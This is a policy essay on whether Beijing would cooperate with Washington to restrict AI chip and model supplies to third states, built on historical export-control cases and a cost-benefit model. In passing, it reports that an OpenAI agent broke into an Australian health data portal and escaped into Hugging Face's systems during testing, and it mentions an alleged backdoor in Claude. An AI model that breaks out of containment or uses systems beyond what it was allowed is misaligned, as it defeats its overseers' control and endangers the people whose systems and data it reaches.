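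On the day the tariff fell, MOFCOM and four other Chinese agencies began to require licences for 13 precursors bound for the United States, Mexico or Canada, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China export controlled more fentanyl precursor to enforce the Kuala Lumpur Deal* (2025). The announcement did not cover other countries, so a trafficker could still send the same chemicals to Guatemala without this licence and then move them to Mexico.

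In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariff, so Washington could no longer use it as a reward or a threat. China kept its controls anyway and added three chemicals in May, after Trump visited Beijing, and two more on September 22, days before Xi went to the White House. The total is now 18, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026). Beijing seems to find the controls useful as a gesture before or after a summit, even when no tariff is at stake. They also cost China little, because these chemicals are a tiny part of its exports.

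Chinese police have cooperated too. In May 2026 American officials gave China information about two suspects, and by mid-August Chinese police had arrested 21 people, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). This contrasts sharply with the case of Li Fangwei and suggests that China can find traders quickly when its leaders want it to. Other cases move slowly. In August 2026 a Chinese court convicted two men on the basis of an American tip from 2023.

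It is hard to say how many lives the controls have saved. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States fell from a peak of 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to about 37,400 in 2025. Liu (2026), in testimony to Congress, cites an argument in the journal *Science* that the fall looks like the result of a shock to the fentanyl supply, possibly caused by Chinese action against precursors. But deaths had already dropped to 47,735 in 2024, so about three-quarters of the decline came before the controls of November 2025. Earlier Chinese measures may have contributed to it. The US State Department still described China's enforcement in 2025 as "uneven and opaque".

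The rule's form would suit an AI restriction well. MOFCOM keeps one list of chemicals and another of countries, and it can add to either with a short notice. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) mentions that a longer list of 41 chemicals applies to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, so China already names individual countries in export rules. But the rule is meant to stop traffickers, and the United States had asked for it. A government that wanted accelerators would react very differently to being put on such a list.

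### Comparing the cases

| | North Korea | Iran pledge, 1997 | Missile pledge, 2000 | Drug chemicals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | The Security Council | Beijing, in a deal with Washington | Beijing, in a deal with Washington | Beijing, in a deal with Washington |
| Who lost supplies | A neighbour and ally | A friendly government | Mainly Pakistan and Iran, neither named | Drug traffickers |
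| What China gained | No direct payment; less risk of war | Access to American reactors | No sanctions; satellite launches | A lower tariff |
| Could others check? | Partly, until the panel ended | Yes for reactors, poorly for parts | Poorly | Partly, through seizures and joint cases |
| How long it lasted | Bans still in force; evasion surged in 2018 | Large projects stayed cancelled; doubts from 2001 | New American sanctions after nine months | Still in force and wider than at first |

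A UN mandate made it easier for China to act against an ally, but did not make enforcement last. The Iran pledge had no such mandate, yet its main part held up better, partly because it covered a few state-run projects that American intelligence could monitor. The missile pledge depended on controlling thousands of small shipments that nobody could monitor, so Chinese officials could ignore or miss them at little risk.

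The benefits China received explain the results much less well. It received something valuable in all three deals with Washington, but the missile deal still went wrong. The drug controls have outlasted the tariff they were meant to reduce. They may be easier to keep because no government friendly to China objects to them.

Large AI clusters, like reactors, are hard to hide and need years of maintenance, so a Chinese company that built one abroad would be easy to identify. A promise that Chinese companies will not build or supply such clusters in a named country is the kind Beijing has kept best. A promise to stop all resale of chips would be more like the missile pledge.

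### Where the analogy with AI fails

China had far more power over North Korea's economy than it has over any country's AI. In 2014 it supplied essentially all of North Korea's refined fuel, whereas Huawei has barely begun to export AI chips. Strict Chinese enforcement of AI restrictions would therefore achieve little unless the United States and its allies also refused to supply the same buyer. North Korea also posed a risk of war on China's border. A foreign laboratory's AI project would be a less obvious danger to China, at least until something went badly wrong.

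Late enforcement is also less useful for AI than for oil. Vehicles need fuel every week, so a government that tightens an oil cap after a year of smuggling can still hurt the target country. A smuggled accelerator works for years, and anyone who has downloaded a model can keep copying it. A delay of two to eight months, like the one over North Korea's dual-use lists, could give a buyer time to get most of what it needed.

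American commercial interests have also changed. In 1997 the United States wanted to sell reactors to China, so rewarding China for giving up nuclear cooperation with Iran also helped American companies. Today American companies compete with Huawei for foreign customers, so Chinese officials could suspect a commercial motive behind a US request to withhold chips. They had no such reason for suspicion when the request concerned drug precursors.

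The older agreements also had stable thresholds. The missile regime set its limits of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres in 1987, and China could still use them in its pledge 13 years later. The average Nvidia accelerator sold in 2026 is already equivalent to almost four of the company's best chips from 2022, and better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model. The two governments would have to renegotiate an AI threshold every year or two, and Beijing could ask for something in return each time.

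## What might bring Beijing to act jointly with Washington?

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, hold talks on AI and warn each other of serious AI incidents. These agreements concern their own conduct. Neither government seems to have publicly proposed keeping advanced AI from another country.

Beijing has good reasons to act with Washington against criminals and terrorists, but weaker reasons to restrict AI supplies to a state. It would be most likely to restrict supplies to a small state if the UN had asked for restrictions, or if the United States and China were also limiting their own AI. It would almost certainly refuse to restrict supplies to Russia.

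### What the two governments have agreed

| Meeting | What they agreed on AI | Third countries or non-state groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons; caution with military AI | Not mentioned |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To restart official AI talks | Non-state groups, in American remarks only |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Not mentioned in either side's AI clause |
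| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | Not mentioned in Xi's reported remarks on AI |

Xi and President Joe Biden's statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. China is sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and to agree it had to differ from Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies.

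The official AI dialogue had met only once, in Geneva in May 2024, before Trump and Xi agreed to restart it two years later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use it to set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. But the Chinese announcement did not describe the scope of the talks, as the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* points out.

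In September, Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, wanting more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, understood that the channel was already running by early October, according to the Chinese state broadcaster's programme *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026).

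The published commitments are limited. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical AI clauses from both governments, which say the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and establish the channel. Neither clause mentions the non-state actors Bessent referred to. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to use the channel or what each side must tell the other. The White House also announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese clause still uses "AI".

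In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report. Trump said joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though in the Xinhua report Xi speaks only of human control of AI in general.

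China and the United States agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could include a joint limit on AI supplies if both governments wanted one.

### Proposals for joint limits

The most developed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Because members would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and check how owners use them. Unlike most supply restrictions, the caps would bind the countries imposing them, so a developing country would face limits that Washington and Beijing also had to obey.

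The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested something smaller, that the new dialogue could produce agreed red lines on subjects including cyber operations, biosecurity and the use of AI by third parties and non-state groups. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers even this too ambitious for now. It recommends frequent contact between technical experts in the two governments and advises against trading concessions. That would make the talks easier to sustain, but it would exclude the kind of bargain that has previously led China to give up sales.

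A proposal published by Lawfare would have the US and Chinese governments pool their AI funding in a joint laboratory with the world's largest stock of computing power. The laboratory would develop one model, adapt it separately for each country, and split the computing power for running it roughly equally. The plan would help the two countries keep their lead without formally banning anyone. Other governments would presumably have to buy access from one of them.

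The Cold War suggests that commercial rivalry need not rule out a joint restriction on AI. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while both backed the non-proliferation regime. But both countries already had large arsenals when they agreed to keep nuclear weapons from others. China is still trying to catch up with the United States in AI, and may not want to lock in the rules while it is behind.

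The Center for American Progress wants Washington and Beijing to give researchers more time to learn how to control AI, because it considers time scarcer than chips, energy or money. Slowing the countries that lead in AI would gain more time than restricting countries far behind them. But if the leading countries slowed down, others could catch up, and Washington and Beijing would have a stronger reason to restrict AI supplies to those countries.

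### What Chinese scholars and officials say

Chinese scholars have written a good deal about the dialogue, but mostly about cooperation on matters other than supply restrictions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area for cooperation. Xiao, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University, suggests voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, compatible watermarks for AI-generated content, and joint work against fraud. These measures would discourage or detect misuse but would not stop any sales.

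Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes extending the Lima statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then taking it to the UN. This would bring more countries into an agreement rather than target them with one.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest to rejecting a joint restriction. She says China would not accept risk or compliance rules that the United States defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. In her view, AI governance must include the Global South and cannot become a closed club of technological powers. A limit on a developing country's accelerators and cloud accounts would conflict with these positions, unless Beijing had helped write it and could show that the country's AI was not civilian.

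An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established think tank, is more open to leadership by the two powers. It argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to bring other countries into an effective system of governance. But it does not suggest that the two countries should deny technology to anyone.

None of the four mentions withholding chips or models from a third country. Neither does a commentary that China Economic Net published after the September agreement, which supports preventing malicious use and condemns technology and trade barriers. Xiao notes that Beijing has not published an agenda for the dialogue, so its officials may have an unstated view. They would have little reason to discuss such a restriction before Washington had offered something in return, because developing countries would also hear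 what they said.

A recent comment from China's foreign ministry was discouraging. On November 16, a reporter asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to Yicai. Beijing could argue that a restriction under a UN resolution was not such a circle, but it would struggle to say this about a private arrangement with Washington.

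### What Beijing would gain

**Beijing might want to reduce criminal misuse of AI.** Criminals with powerful AI could attack Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as American ones. The two governments already cooperate against drug trafficking and telecommunications fraud, and Xi said in Shenzhen that this work had gone well and could go further. They could easily extend it to AI-enabled fraud.

**Less risk of losing control.** The Chinese think-tank essay warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. In October, the CCTV programme described how an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health data portal. It also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who compared the problem to nuclear war and said rivals can cooperate because no country wants AI to take over.

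This gives the United States and China a strong reason to limit themselves, since their laboratories build the most capable models, but a weaker reason to restrict a small state that could not build such models.

Beijing might act with Washington to preserve their joint lead in AI, because it would have only one serious competitor if nobody else could catch up. But several of the countries best placed to catch up, such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, are American allies, which Washington would be very unlikely to restrict. Most other countries matter more to Beijing as customers for Chinese models than as competitors.

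**Relief from American chip controls** could be Beijing's largest gain. Permission to buy 100,000 Nvidia chips would give China as much computing power as 44% of Huawei's output for 2026.

Permission to buy American AI chips gives Beijing a reason to cooperate only if Washington would not have granted it anyway. By May 2026 Washington had already approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of these chips to China, so Beijing may expect to get some without helping to enforce restrictions on other countries. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times argue that American curbs push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If Beijing agrees, it will offer less each year in return for looser curbs as Huawei's chips improve.

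### What Beijing would lose

China would lose few sales at present because Huawei can sell its accelerators at home, but the damage to China's standing would be much greater. Beijing has just founded an AI cooperation organisation, and the same commentators see its partnerships with 28 countries as one reason Washington wanted to talk. Restricting one of those partners would make the others doubt the value of their own partnerships.

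Relations with Russia would suffer even more if Russia were the target. In Lima, Beijing accepted a statement whose wording Moscow disliked but which took nothing away from Russia, whereas denying chips to Russia's army while it is at war would be a hostile act.

Beijing also has reason to doubt that Washington would honor an agreement. Xiao describes relations worsening over the summer, while both governments were preparing for talks. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, some in Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. MOFCOM responded by accusing Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The distrust is mutual. A Chinese vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

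Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a round of talks. But in November, Washington's licensing rule for AI chips bound for five countries took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Analysts named new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

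One incident gives Beijing an argument against restricting open models. According to Xiao, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during testing, and an open-source model from Z.ai helped contain it. Chinese officials could say that defenders everywhere need such models. The incident doesn't show that open models are safe on balance, since attackers can download them too.

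### Putting the gains and costs together

A simple inequality shows how these reasons combine. Beijing would come out ahead by joining if:

e × (M + C + L) + q × R > S + D + P

The letters on the left are gains and probabilities, and those on the right are costs:

- **M, C and L** are what it would be worth to Beijing to remove entirely the target's contribution to misuse, loss of control and competition with the two leading powers.
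- **e** is the share of that contribution which Chinese help would actually remove.
- **R** is the value of what Washington offers, and **q** is the chance that Washington delivers it.
- **S, D and P** are lost sales, lost standing among developing countries, and damage to relations with the target and its friends.

Each value in the table is what Beijing might pay, in billions of dollars, for a gain or to avoid a cost. The numbers are illustrative. In the refused-buyer example, declining to backfill roughly halved the computing power the buyer could obtain, so e is 0.5 in every column. Beijing gives Washington an even chance of keeping its word, so q is also 0.5. The small state is a developing country with no close ties to China.

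| | Criminal group | Small state | Small state, with a UN mandate | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (M) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of control (C) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-power lead (L) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| American offer (R) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| **Expected gain** | **5** | **6** | **3** | **14** |
| Lost sales (S) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Standing (D) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Relations (P) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
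| **Total cost** | **1** | **7** | **2** | **36** |
| Does Beijing join? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

For example, the gain from restricting the small state is half of 6 for the reduced danger plus half of 6 for the American offer. Someone who thinks Beijing cares less about its reputation, or more about AI accidents, can change the entries and may get a different answer.

### A criminal group

Beijing would join Washington against a criminal group without asking for concessions, because the group would endanger both countries and acting against it would offend no government. Its cooperation would also depend on what the agreement covers. Checking cloud customers and banning the sale of hacking tools would place little burden on China.

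China would lose more from a ban on publishing the strongest open-weight models. Its laboratories would lose foreign users, worth perhaps 3, and developing countries would lose free models, which might raise China's loss of standing to 4. The total loss of 7 would exceed the gain of 5, so Beijing would not join. If the ban were effective enough to raise e to 0.8, the gain would be 8 and Beijing would join. But the ban could be that effective only if American and other foreign laboratories also stopped publishing models of the same strength, since a criminal can download whichever one is available. Beijing would therefore probably insist on equal limits for American open models.

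### A small state

The small state is the closest case in the table, and several changes would reverse the answer.

Beijing would join if it trusted Washington more. With the other numbers unchanged, it would need to think Washington was more than two-thirds likely to deliver its side of the deal. If Washington kept a series of promises on tariffs and chips, that could do more to persuade Beijing than a larger offer.

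Secrecy would also help. Suppose Beijing privately told Huawei to decline the order and thought there was a 40% chance the press would find out. The expected loss of standing would fall from 5 to 2 and the total loss from 7 to 4, which is less than the gain of 6. But Washington would have to reward Beijing without attracting attention. If it approved a large chip sale to China just after Huawei had turned down a foreign government, reporters would probably connect the two.

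A UN mandate would further reduce the drawbacks of joining for China, because it could say it was obeying international law. In the table, Beijing then joins without any American compensation. Chinese officials have favoured the UN as the main channel for AI governance since at least the 2024 Geneva talks, according to the Chinese government's account of them.

Capping AI training in the United States and China could have a similar effect. Companies could then use a small state with many chips to do what they could not do at home. The danger of losing control of AI there would be greater, and Beijing might value removing that danger at 15 instead of 3. Its gain would be 9 even without a payment, compared with a cost of 7. This calculation leaves out the cap's cost to China's own laboratories, which could be far more than either figure. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Brookings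 doubts that either government would currently accept binding limits on its military capabilities.

The value of e may be far below 0.5 today. If Huawei could spare only 2,000 chips, the number it offered Egypt, declining the sale would reduce the buyer's computing power by about 2%. Beijing would gain almost no safety, and Washington would have little reason to offer much. A bargain over Huawei's exports may therefore have to wait until Huawei exports more, although Beijing will then have more to lose from limiting them.

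### Russia and other partners

No plausible American offer would persuade Beijing to enforce restrictions against Russia. If Beijing saw a 50% chance that Washington would deliver, the offer would have to be worth 64, more than three times the figure in the table. Even if Beijing were certain that Washington would deliver, the offer would have to be worth 32. A Security Council mandate would not solve this, because Russia could veto it.

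The figure of 30 for damaged relations with Russia is the least certain number in the table but also the most important. It reflects China's interest in keeping a friendly neighbour that has a long shared border, energy to sell and a UN Security Council veto. At the offer shown, the answer would change only if this figure fell below 8, which might happen if Russia used AI in a way that directly threatened China.

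Including Russia in an agreement looks more realistic. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in China in November 2026 and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Russia also has terrorists and hackers to worry about, and a three-way rule against non-state groups would not require Beijing to choose between its partners. But Western governments would doubt Moscow's good faith, since they have long accused it of tolerating criminal hackers.

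Pakistan would fall somewhere between the small state and Russia. Beijing went ahead with reactors there despite American objections, so it would probably demand much more in return for joining restrictions on Pakistan than on a country with which it had few ties.

### Would Washington pay?

The United States would have to decide whether Chinese help was worth what it gave China in return. In the example of the refused buyer, Huawei kept 59,000 H100-equivalents from a third country by not selling to it. If Washington rewarded this by letting China, its main rival, buy 100,000 Nvidia chips, China would gain 390,000 H100-equivalents. Beyond about 15,000 Nvidia chips, China would gain more computing power than the third country had been denied.

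That trade could still make sense if the target were much more dangerous than China, such as a government that might share pathogen designs with terrorists. For most small states, American officials would probably prefer to leave the gap open. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China in AI, and the administration kept chip controls out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

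Washington could also offer concessions that don't involve sending China chips. It could promise not to impose sanctions over distillation, reduce a tariff, or withdraw its warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips may be a crime. However, withdrawing the warning would make it easier for Huawei to sell accelerators to every country outside the agreement, and American companies would object.

The two sides also disagree about who needs a deal more. Bessent said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. The Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said that Washington wanted to talk because China was gaining the upper hand. If each side believes the other is negotiating from weakness, each will expect the other to make the concessions.

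### Would Washington trust Chinese enforcement?

American opinion on talking to China does not strictly follow party lines. Semafor reports that even supporters of talks are wary of trusting Beijing, and that sceptics fear talks could backfire. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, is open to the idea but wants details. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and the accusations of AI theft.

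Washington could check some Chinese promises itself, since large computing clusters are hard to hide. But a private instruction to Huawei to withhold chips would leave no trace. If no chips arrived, American officials could not tell whether Beijing had intervened or Huawei had run short, so they would be making concessions for an outcome that might have happened anyway.

Delivering the chips in stages would limit what each side could lose if the other broke the deal. Suppose Washington offered Beijing 16,000 Nvidia chips in four quarterly batches of 4,000. If a Huawei cluster appeared in the restricted country after the first batch, Washington would stop deliveries, having handed over only a quarter of the chips. If Washington stopped without cause, Huawei could supply the restricted country.

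The exchange would still be uneven, because a delivered chip works for years and Beijing could end its restraint at any time. Washington would want to hold back most of the chips until the end, while Beijing, which also doubts American promises, would want more of them at the start. Allowing China to rent chips in American data centres would suit this bargain better than selling them, because the owner can cut off a customer. But China would value renting less for the same reason, and the November rule moved American policy in the other direction.

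Washington also dislikes the idea of a UN mandate to restrict a state, although such a mandate would make Beijing's choice easiest. Trump rejected global regulation of AI in November as Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A mandate would probably need a shared definition of dangerous AI, and American officials would worry that others could later apply it to American companies. Washington could more easily accept a Security Council resolution limited to terrorists and criminals, because it could require every government to keep certain hacking and biological tools away from such groups without limiting how American companies develop AI.
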